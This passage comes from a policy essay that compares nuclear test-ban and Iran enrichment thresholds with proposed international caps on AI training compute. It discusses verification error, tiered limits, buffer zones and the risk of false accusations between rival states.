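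Breaches of an earlier treaty caused much less public trouble. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, but some underground tests by both superpowers leaked gas and particles across borders. Documents from the National Security Archive (2013) show that for years the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over these leaks. How strongly they complained about a breach seems to have depended at least as much on their wider relations as on how clear the evidence was.

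### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration preferred a measuring system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and they calculate the yield from how quickly the cable shortens. The administration expected the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But the method requires foreign staff at every test, and at around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the cable's distance from the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

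In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's site and at its own. CORRTEX, the American method, put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that an American instrument had registered an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. The State Department insisted that the test conformed to the treaty. It was very likely right, because the excess over 150 kilotons was well within the method's error. But American officials now had to argue, as seismologists had about Soviet tests, that a reading above the limit didn't prove a violation.

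The two governments agreed on a new protocol in 1990. The Arms Control Association lists its verification methods as shock wave measurement, seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. The protocol kept the sharp limit at 150 kilotons but set lower thresholds for verification. Each country could inspect the site of any test the other planned above 35 kilotons, and measure the shock wave of any planned above 50. In a report that February, President George H. W. Bush had already softened the charge of likely violations, saying only that "past evidence suggested" them. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

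Better measurement clearly helped, but the Cold War was also ending, and it's hard to separate their effects. There was little chance to see how well the protocol worked, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

### How far the parallel holds

A 160-kiloton test taught its designers almost nothing that a 150-kiloton test would not have. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested larger designs before 1976, and more accurate missiles were making high yields less important. A training run 7% over a compute cap would probably gain just as little. The two cases differ when violations are larger. After a 300-kiloton test, a state still needs years to manufacture and deploy the weapon, but a model trained with several times the permitted compute may be ready to use and copy on the day the run ends.

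The Office of Technology Assessment argued that the more a country could gain by cheating, the greater the risk of detection must be to deter it. It therefore advised against setting a threshold where tests slightly above the line would be especially significant. Negotiators of a compute cap can't be sure of following that advice, because they don't know at what level of compute dangerous capabilities begin.

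Weapon designers usually needed several tests, each of which raised the chance of discovery, but an AI developer may need only one training run. With the same measurement error, one run at twice the limit would have about one chance in 40 of appearing to comply, compared with one in 64,000 for three such violations. Analysts could also compare more than 200 Soviet explosions with the pattern expected from honest testing, which they could not do with a single suspicious training run.

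Seismic stations around the world can also detect an explosion near 150 kilotons. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, describes detecting and identifying such tests as easy and only estimating their yield as "remarkably contentious". A training run produces no comparable signal, so a rival may first have to establish that it took place. But unlike a nuclear device, the chips survive the run, and inspectors who gain access can count them and examine power records and logs.

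Calibration could help with compute too. An American analyst who assumed that Chinese data centres got the same useful work from each chip as American ones would repeat the mistake of applying the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. Each country could do a training run of known size in a data centre open to the other, and the visiting country could compare its outside estimate with the true figure. That would make estimates for declared sites more accurate but would do little to help find hidden ones.

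The Office of Technology Assessment thought a test limit could start at 10 kilotons and fall as monitors gained experience. But a compute cap might have to fall as algorithms improve, even if monitors aren't ready.

The most important difference from a limit on AI training compute may be how states respond to a suspected breach. No one had threatened to attack a test site over an estimated yield of 225 kilotons, so American officials could be wrong about Soviet tests for years without starting a war. The treaty's history is good evidence that rivals can live with a sharp numerical limit and imperfect measurements when they usually respond to a suspected breach with a protest or a meeting of experts. We can't infer from it whether they could have done so under a standing threat of sabotage.

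## What happened when lines were drawn around Iran's uranium enrichment?

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme involved threats of force, unlike the one over Soviet nuclear tests. American and Israeli leaders discussed an attack for more than a decade before they carried one out, and for much of that time they argued in public about what should trigger it.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. A country's stockpile is the amount of uranium it holds at each enrichment level.

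Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, while the percentage of uranium-235 is still low. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% there are 26, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. A country that has reached 20% has therefore removed about 97% of the unwanted atoms. This left governments with many places to draw a line. They could cap the enrichment level, the quantity at a given level, or the number of centrifuges, or they could set a minimum "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

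### Three lines in 2012

By 2012 Iran was enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, officially to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. President Barack Obama's line was that Iran must not acquire a nuclear weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to deny it even the capability to make one. At the United Nations on 27 September 2012, he set a limit on quantity and drew it in red marker across a cartoon of a bomb. His limit was that Iran must not accumulate enough 20% uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment, which analysts usually put at about 240 kg of uranium gas.

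Israel and the United States disagreed partly because they had different weapons. Lebovic explains that Israel lacked America's refuelling aircraft and largest bunker-busting bombs, so it wanted a line that Iran would reach while Israel could still destroy the programme by itself. The United States could wait longer because it had those aircraft and bombs.

The political scientists Hymans and Gratias argue that the dispute also rested on an unstated technical assumption. Under Netanyahu's position, a bomb's worth of enriched uranium was practically a bomb. Obama's position relied on Iran testing a device before it built an arsenal, which would give the world an unmistakable signal. Hymans and Gratias find Obama's line easier to defend because they consider it very unlikely that Iran would rely on untested bombs, as Israel is believed to have done.

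Enriched uranium is not a weapon, just as a large training run is not necessarily a dangerous model. But an enforcer also needs a line that leaves it time to act. Lebovic points out that Iran could enrich and hide a large amount of uranium before testing a device, and by then there would be far more targets to hit. A line drawn at the test would be clear but possibly too late, like a capability test on a finished AI model.

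There is no agreed figure even for how much uranium is enough for one bomb. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, uses about 16 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The standard unit of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes, is equivalent to nearly 28 kg at the same enrichment.

### Staying under Netanyahu's line

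Michael Singh, a former White House official, defended red lines two weeks after Netanyahu's speech. He thought they would help diplomacy and prevent war, because Iran had always advanced carefully and would avoid any step it knew would bring a devastating response. But in *Defining Our Red Lines*, Singh (2012) thought a single line would not be enough. Iran could convert some of its 20% uranium into reactor fuel whenever the stock grew too large. It could also make small batches at 60% without first accumulating a bomb's worth at 20%, or keep to low enrichment while it installed better centrifuges. He wanted further lines on enrichment levels, centrifuges and inspectors' access, which Washington could announce or convey privately.

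Iran's conduct over the next year fitted this forecast well. The IAEA's quarterly reports gave these totals for 20% uranium, measured as gas:

| Report | Produced so far | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg |
| November 2012 | 233 kg | 135 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |

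Conversion kept Iran's stock below the 240 kg line, which it would otherwise have passed around the end of 2012. The stock grew only about half as fast as production. Over the same period, Iran raised the number of older centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, from about 9,300 to 15,400, and added about 1,000 of a more advanced type. The line was incomplete in Altman and Miller's terms, because Iran could add centrifuges without crossing it.

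Iran's restraint on 20% uranium began before Netanyahu's speech, so the speech may not explain it. The August figures, published before he spoke, show that Iran had already converted or set aside about half of what it had made. Its leaders may have been watching the same quantity for their own reasons, or responding to earlier private warnings.

An interim agreement in November 2013 then stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 20%. Iran also agreed to get rid of its 20% stock, install no more centrifuges and admit inspectors daily, in return for modest sanctions relief.

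### The 2015 deal and its small breaches

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, replaced the argument over one line with limits on many things. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. It had to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, and use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment. Together these limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Slightly exceeding any one of them would shorten that time very little.

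Two early breaches concerned heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium for weapons. The deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and said that Iran would offer any surplus for export. Inspectors found 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 in November, excesses of 0.7% and 0.1%. The IAEA's director general expressed concern on the second occasion, and within a month Iran had shipped 11 tonnes abroad. The wording left room to argue about whether 130 tonnes was a strict limit, but the parties did not have to settle that question because Iran could correct the excess by exporting it.

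The parties also had to decide what counted towards the limit of 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. By early 2017 Iran was close to the limit, partly because of enriched material stuck in the pipes of a processing plant. The parties agreed that this material was unrecoverable and should not count, and the official stock fell by about half, to 102 kg of uranium. A similar ruling for compute might exclude computation that a developer loses to a hardware fault.

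The deal set up a joint commission of its eight participants, which had 15 days to resolve a complaint. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, a three-member panel could give a non-binding opinion, and the commission had five more days to consider it. If the complainant was still dissatisfied and thought the breach was significant, it could stop carrying out some or all of its own obligations and notify the UN Security Council. The Council would then vote on a resolution to *continue* lifting UN sanctions, and the old sanctions would return if the resolution did not pass within 30 days. Under this procedure, known as snapback, neither Russia nor China could protect Iran with a veto.

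A complaint could go from a first meeting to full UN sanctions in about 65 days. Inspectors seeking access to a suspicious site had a faster procedure, which lasted at most 24 days and ended with a vote that needed the support of five of the eight participants. But restoring sanctions was a hard response to use for small violations. Iran had stated in the agreement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop observing its limits, so a government that restored them risked losing the agreement it was trying to enforce.

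Lebovic thinks such an agreement can work without perfect verification, because even a small chance of detection may deter a cautious government that values the deal. He thought the debate over the agreement, like the one over red lines, neglected whether Iran would keep wanting to comply, though the United States was the first party to leave.

### Breaches by instalment

President Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran within its main limits. Iran kept to those limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would reduce its compliance in stages and gave the remaining parties 60 days to provide economic relief.

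| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock reaches 205 kg of uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment passes 3.67% and soon reaches about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Iran drops the limits on research with advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain; heavy water reaches 131.5 tonnes |
| 5 January 2020 | Iran renounces the remaining limits on its centrifuges |
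| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% resumes at Fordow |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran ends the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| 17 April 2021 | Inspectors confirm enrichment to 60% at Natanz |

The first breach was about 1% over the limit, and Iran announced it in advance. Iran could reverse most of the early steps within weeks by diluting uranium or disconnecting machines, and for months it said it would do so if it received the promised economic benefits. The small steps resembled salami tactics, except that Iran wanted others to notice each one. The later steps followed attacks as well as sanctions. Iran resumed enriching to 20% after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and moved to 60% less than a week after an explosion at Natanz. It blamed Israel for both attacks.

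The Trump administration responded in 2019 with a new red line. *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail* (Nephew, 2019) describes it as a refusal to accept any reduction in Iran's one-year breakout time. Breakout time was closer to what worried people than a limit in kilograms, but it was harder to observe. The Arms Control Association's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* objected that Iran could hold back only if it knew when it was approaching the limit. Breakout time is an estimate that depends on how well the centrifuges work and how Iran would connect them, so each government could honestly calculate a different figure.

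Iran crossed that line without being attacked for it. By December 2021, its breakout time was probably as short as a month, according to the Foreign Affairs article *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021). Miller had also helped write the 2017 theory of red lines.

Iran soon passed Netanyahu's old line too. His 240 kg of gas contains about 162 kg of uranium, and in February 2022 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 182 kg at 20% and 33 kg at 60%. Israel had a different prime minister by then but was no less worried about Iran. In 2012 that quantity of 20% uranium was supposed to justify a war, but ten years later Iran passed it with little public notice because attention had shifted to the 60% uranium.

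The deal's procedure did little to stop this. Britain, France and Germany began the dispute process in January 2020, then extended it and did not take the matter to the Security Council. The United States tried to trigger snapback that August, but most Council members said the country had given up that right by leaving the deal.

### The line that held

Iran was already enriching uranium to 60%, so the obvious place left for a line was 90%. Brewer and Miller proposed that President Joe Biden commit to using force if Iran began enriching to that level. *Of Carrots and Sticks* (2021), a reply on a trade-law blog, called the threat of force "delusional" and argued for economic relief instead. Brewer and Miller wanted to stop Iran at the enrichment stage because the later work of building a warhead for a missile would be much harder to detect and stop. That work would probably take another year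 or two, but inspectors didn't monitor it.

The European powers threatened a lesser penalty for crossing the same line. In 2023 they said they would restore UN sanctions if Iran enriched uranium to weapons grade, according to Foreign Affairs (2024), and Iran threatened in return to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That January, inspectors had found particles enriched to nearly 84% at Fordow, which Iran blamed on unintended fluctuations. The IAEA investigated, said the evidence was not inconsistent with this explanation, and had no more questions by May. It could settle the matter because its inspectors were on the site and could take more samples.

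No one has shown that Iran ever produced a stock of uranium enriched to 90%, but its stock at 60% grew from 10 kg in August 2021 to 128 kg in late 2023, 275 kg in February 2025 and 440.9 kg shortly before the attacks in June 2025. By the IAEA's yardstick, that last amount was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. JINSA's *Our Iran Policy Has Failed* complained that Iran was amassing material just under a longstanding American red line. Lebovic had warned that a rival may "snuggle up to the line". The bright line at 90% apparently influenced how far Iran enriched but did little to make its neighbours feel safer.

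Iran could still reduce its production and stockpile as well as increase them. Under an informal understanding with Washington in mid-2023, it slowed its production of uranium enriched to 60%, but sped up again that November. Between January and March 2024, it diluted a little of its 60% stockpile after Western officials had warned it in private. Eric Brewer, who had worked on Iran at the US National Security Council, recounts this in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). The dilution made no difference to breakout time, but it was Iran's first reduction of that stockpile, and both sides understood the signal. A government can signal restraint by moving a little further from a line, which it could not do if all that mattered was whether it had crossed.

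### Iran's own red lines

Iran also drew lines, and they worked less well. In April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consulate building in Damascus, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Before Israel responded, the commander responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites said that an attack on them could lead Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine, which officially ruled out nuclear weapons. A former official instead drew the line at any attack on Iranian soil, while an adviser to the supreme leader drew it at a threat to the state's existence.

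Within days Israel destroyed air defences near an Iranian nuclear site but did not hit the site itself. The strike crossed the line against attacks on Iranian soil, but not the commander's line against attacks on nuclear sites. In October Israel attacked missile factories and more air defences. Iran did not build a bomb, and its public threats to do so became rarer even as the danger to its nuclear sites grew. Brewer infers that Iranian leaders had come to see the threats as an invitation to attack. Syria had put Obama in a similar position, but he could find a way out through an agreement. To carry out its threat, Iran would have had to race for a bomb while Israeli intelligence watched.

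Iran also seriously risked causing a false alarm. After the April missile attack, it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, probably because it feared bombing. An anxious government could have mistaken the closure for the start of a rush to produce weapons-grade uranium.

### The strikes of June 2025

In the spring of 2025 the United States and Iran negotiated through Oman, and Trump allowed 60 days for a deal. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, then described any enrichment in Iran as a red line, even at 1%. Zero was the clearest possible limit because it differs in kind from any other. But Iran had long refused to give up enrichment on its own territory, so it was less willing to accept zero than any other limit.

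On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next morning, which Trump counted as one day past the 60-day deadline he had given Iran to make a deal. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later.

No published limit explains when Israel attacked. Iran had not enriched to 90%, and it had been well past every other limit for years. American intelligence still judged that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised a weapon. Brewer lists many likely reasons for Israel's decision. Iranian scientists had been doing research that would shorten the path to a bomb, and Iran seemed about to produce many more missiles. Israel had become more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack of October 2023, while Iran's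 air defences and its ally Hezbollah had been severely weakened. Above all, Trump was willing to let Israel attack, whereas Biden had urged it to leave the nuclear sites alone. Brewer judges that the failure came from many provocations over time, not from a final one.

This result is awkward for supporters of bright lines. A line deters best when the other side believes it will be safe if it doesn't cross. Iran stayed below 90% and was bombed anyway, so a future government in its position has less reason to trust such a limit. That government may also conclude that Iran should have crossed the line quickly and in secret.

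The deal's most severe penalty, the "snapback" of UN sanctions, came after Iran was bombed. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. The deal's series of diplomatic steps had existed for ten years, but Israel had never been a party to the deal, which did not oblige it to wait for the last step.

### From inspections to guesswork

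The strikes wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but they also left the outside world knowing far less about Iran's uranium. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, according to its report of 13 November 2026, printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information.

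A much larger American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, targeting Iran's government as well as its armed forces. In June, American officials described a memorandum with Iran that would waive some sanctions and call for diluting its enriched uranium "at minimum", according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum provided for 60 days of talks on a permanent agreement, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reported that no negotiations on nuclear limits had begun by mid-November. On 29 November, Iran's foreign minister said there was nothing new to report on diplomacy, according to TASS's *Iran’s plan for reopening Strait of Hormuz still on table*.

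Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Now the IAEA can't say where the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium is. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared on the eve of the war, or whether there is any uranium in it. Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while Trump keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*. A numerical limit agreed now would have to begin with a search for the uranium.

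A strike on a data centre could likewise end whatever access inspectors had, while the accused state might still have copies of the model.

### Time to talk, or time to get used to it?

Graduated steps gave governments time for diplomacy. Almost six years passed between Iran's first small breach and the attack. In that time, governments held long talks on reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, reached the informal understanding of 2023, and negotiated again in 2025. If the 2015 deal had called for force as soon as Iran exceeded 300 kg, the war might have started in July 2019 over about two kilograms of excess low-enriched uranium.

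Diplomacy still failed. Iran balked at draft terms in March 2022 and again that September, according to Brewer and Rome (2023), and made demands it probably knew the West could not meet. Each step also changed what others would tolerate. After Iran enriched to 60%, enrichment to 20% no longer seemed urgent to negotiators who had once worked to end it. Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, had argued in The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* that constantly shifting lines erode the credibility of those who set them. The record from 2012 to 2022 supports him, since two conspicuous lines, on the 20% stock and on breakout time, lapsed without the threatened response.

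But Israel grew more concerned as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew, even though each new breach had become familiar. When Iran became weak enough to attack, the accumulated breaches were a large part of the case for attacking. Getting used to the breaches delayed the crisis and probably made it worse, since Iran had far more enriched uranium in 2025 than in 2019.

Singh was more accurate than his critics about tactics. He foresaw the move to 60% enrichment, and Iran usually avoided steps it expected to provoke an attack. His broader claim, that lines would help diplomacy, holds for some private warnings but not for the period as a whole. Lebovic's advice to pay attention to goals is sound, but it would not have ended the argument in 2025, because American and Israeli officials had similar information about Iran's intentions and still weighed it differently. As Iran got closer to a bomb,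 its intentions also mattered less to those who feared it, because those intentions could change within weeks.

The case offers only limited evidence for a debate about AI. It is one country's history, and a regional war and three changes of American president altered it as much as any limit did. Iran was also far weaker than the states that threatened it. They could bomb its laboratories with little fear that it would bomb theirs. The United States and China could not assume that about each other. Finally, Iran was never bound by most of the lines. It had agreed to the 3.67% and 300 kg limits but not to 20% or 90%, and its mission in Vienna still insists that the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, according to ABNA's *Критика представительства Ирана в Вене в адрес двойственного подхода Гросси*.

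The graduated system is the hardest part to judge because the United States withdrew. From January 2016 to May 2018, while all the parties took part, the breaches were tiny and were settled in meetings. That record is encouraging but short, and Iran had strong reasons to comply while sanctions were being lifted. Iran's later breaches were a response to the American withdrawal, and the dispute procedure gave Iran no way to bring the United States back.

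## Do tiers and buffer zones soften the edge?

Most compute-cap proposals set more than one limit, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, has unusually detailed tiers. It would let developers do small training runs freely, require approval for medium ones, and ban large ones.

### Three training runs under MIRI's draft

Suppose a university laboratory wants to train a model with 10^21 FLOP. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 H100s would finish in about 17 and a half hours. The laboratory would not need to report the run or get permission, because the rules on individual runs begin at 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s are the most computing power anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. If the laboratory rented a larger cluster, inspectors would monitor the chips even though the run was exempt. The draft's research ban would still apply, so the laboratory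 could not use the run to develop better ways of training general-purpose AI.

A company might plan a training run of 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy 100 H100s for about 12 days. Its government must report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. The technical body receives the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

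If the company were improving an existing model, it could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but the separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

The draft forbids a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A government that discovers one on its territory must halt and report it, and the developer may resume only if the technical body agrees. The technical body can grant exemptions, but either the United States or China can veto them.

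The middle tier helps most with runs just below the upper limit. If the only rule were a ban above 10^24 FLOP, a rival would have to judge from outside whether a run of 9 × 10^23 was legal. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would already have approved that run and could monitor it. A run that needs no approval is at least 100 times smaller than a forbidden one, so a rival is unlikely to confuse the two even with a very poor estimate.

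The top line is still sharp, and one clause in the draft's definitions makes it sharper. Unauthorised development that violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that reached 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP because it had to repeat work after a hardware fault would fall under the same presumption as one secretly trying to build a superintelligence. Brodie's complaint about firebreaks applies here, since the clause infers the intention from the crossing. The clause also doesn't make clear whether an undeclared run of 10^23 FLOP violates "the limits". If it does, the presumption also covers companies that merely failed to declare a run.

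### A gradual approach to a sudden limit

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach such an agreement. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The United States and China begin with a joint declaration in which they promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. In the second stage, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. The third stage is for negotiating limits and testing ways to verify them, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the last two stages, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and eventually builds it safely.

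In this scenario, trust grows step by step, but developers go from having no compute cap to a cap of 10^24 FLOP all at once. Governments could instead start with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and lower it by a factor of ten every year or two. This would give inspectors easier cases to learn on and companies time to adjust.

MIRI would probably answer that models trained under a high initial cap would still exist after the cap was lowered. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, also a MIRI paper, that governments would then have to control the use of any dangerous model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. This is a good reason to set the prohibition low from the start if the danger may be close, but it does not justify delaying the second stage's notifications, which would give both governments practice with a numerical threshold while a mistake would still do very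 little harm.

The draft does phase in control of chips. Under its timetable, governments begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They then have until the end of the second year to find the remaining clusters, down to 16 chips. Large clusters come first because they are the easiest to find and can break the training limits fastest.

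Scher and colleagues admit that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips. The timetable also conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives each country 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100s. If inspectors found an unregistered cluster of 50 chips in the sixth month, one government could call it a violation and another unfinished work. Negotiators would have to resolve this conflict, because a grace period helps only if all parties know when it ends.

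### Where other proposals put their tiers

An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil has almost the same structure as MIRI's. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits, from 10^21. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets both thresholds much higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists his proposal as licensing from 10^25 FLOP and a ban above 10^27, and gives the same figures for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan that Miotti wrote with others.

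The Existential Risk Observatory proposed a different kind of treaty in 2025, under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

| Proposal | Duties begin | Prohibition begins |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP: safeguards and audits | 10^24 FLOP |
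| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, given as an example | Above a threshold that experts revise |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP: licence | 10^27 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP: licence | 10^27 FLOP |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Above a compute threshold: audits | When safety institutes find the risk unacceptable |

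The prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000. At MIRI's assumed speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours but need more than three years to reach 10^27. The higher limit is therefore far easier to police. But the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the higher limit would let licensed companies train even larger models. MIRI wants to stop that kind of development, and a licensing tier would make it an ordinary regulated business.

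Two proposals can also use the same number and mean different things by it. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers but don't explain how to count a run that uses 8-bit numbers. MIRI's draft counts the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's count. Miotti and Wasil would also ban possessing or using models above their limit, including existing ones, which MIRI would let people keep using.

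The "Compute Pause Button" paper, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is also ambiguous about what its limit does. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it. Koopmanschap, who also worked on that paper, and Barten list the same figure as a strict prohibition. Two governments could likewise disagree during a crisis about whether the figure is a trigger for scrutiny or a ban.

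Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path* add a useful second limit, on how fast a cluster may compute. Aguirre's maximum is 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach his ban at 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* allows 10^19 per second, which extends the time to more than three years. A rival that suspected a violation would have months to ask questions. MIRI's draft has no maximum speed for monitored data centres, so a government that expelled the inspectors could train a forbidden model within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips leave little time to react, but they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

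The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty sets no prohibited compute level, and it could respond to evidence that a FLOP count misses. But its most important limit depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, and American and Chinese institutes might well disagree about a model built by one of their own companies. Licensing schemes have a similar problem. *A Narrow Path* relies on independent national regulators that can shut down projects, revoke licences and dissolve companies, but *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that such independence isn't really an aspiration in China's political system. MIRI's proposal would send in inspectors from both countries, so neither would have to depend on the other's regulator.

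MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement repeats all three training thresholds unchanged, and Barnett also builds his plan around a prohibited amount of training compute.

### How much room would prevent false alarms?

A buffer zone is a margin between what developers do and the point at which a rival alleges a breach. MIRI says its low limit leaves "breathing room", but that room lies between the limit and the danger. It protects against better algorithms, but it doesn't protect an honest developer working just under the limit, at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, from an allegation of breach.

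An invented example shows how large a buffer might have to be. Suppose a rival's estimates of training compute are within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, are as likely to be too high as too low, and have lognormal errors (their logarithms follow a bell curve). The factor of two is an assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. So there is no record of how accurate outside estimates would be.

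On a bell curve, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. One standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.354. If the limit is L and the true size of the run is C, the limit lies

z = ln(L/C) / 0.354

standard deviations above the true value. The chance of a false alarm is the share of the bell curve beyond z. For a run exactly at the limit, z is 0 and the chance is 50%. For a run at half the limit, z is 1.96 and the chance is 2.5%.

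A false alarm is unlikely for any single run, but a country might do 20 such runs a year. The chance that none of them looks like a breach is 0.975^20, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

| Size of each run | Chance that one run looks like a breach | Chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 70% of the limit | 16% | 97% |
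| Half the limit | 2.5% | 40% |
| A third of the limit | 0.1% | 2% |
| A quarter of the limit | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The risk of a false alarm falls steeply between a half and a quarter of the limit, so a margin that looks generous can still be too small. False alarms can also outnumber real violations. If a rival secretly trained a model at twice the limit once every ten years, the monitoring state would catch about one violation per decade. Over the same decade, 200 honest runs at half the limit would produce about five false alarms, so roughly five accusations in six would be wrong. If the honest runs stayed at a quarter of the limit, fewer than one accusation in 100 would be wrong.

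A margin this wide makes developers give up three-quarters of the compute that the agreement allows them. Better measurement would let them use more of it. If estimates were usually right within a factor of 1.3, a developer could use 77% of the limit with the same 2.5% chance of a false alarm that it faced before at half the limit. For a developer that makes 20 runs a year at half the limit, adding a second, equally good estimate of each run and averaging the logarithms of the two would also cut the yearly chance of a false alarm from 40% to about 5%.

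All these figures assume that the errors are independent. If analysts make the same wrong assumption about every data centre, as Americans did about the rock under the Soviet test site, all 20 estimates will be too high. The margin then has to cover this shared error too, and more estimates of the same kind won't reduce it.

### Accusing a rival only at twice the limit

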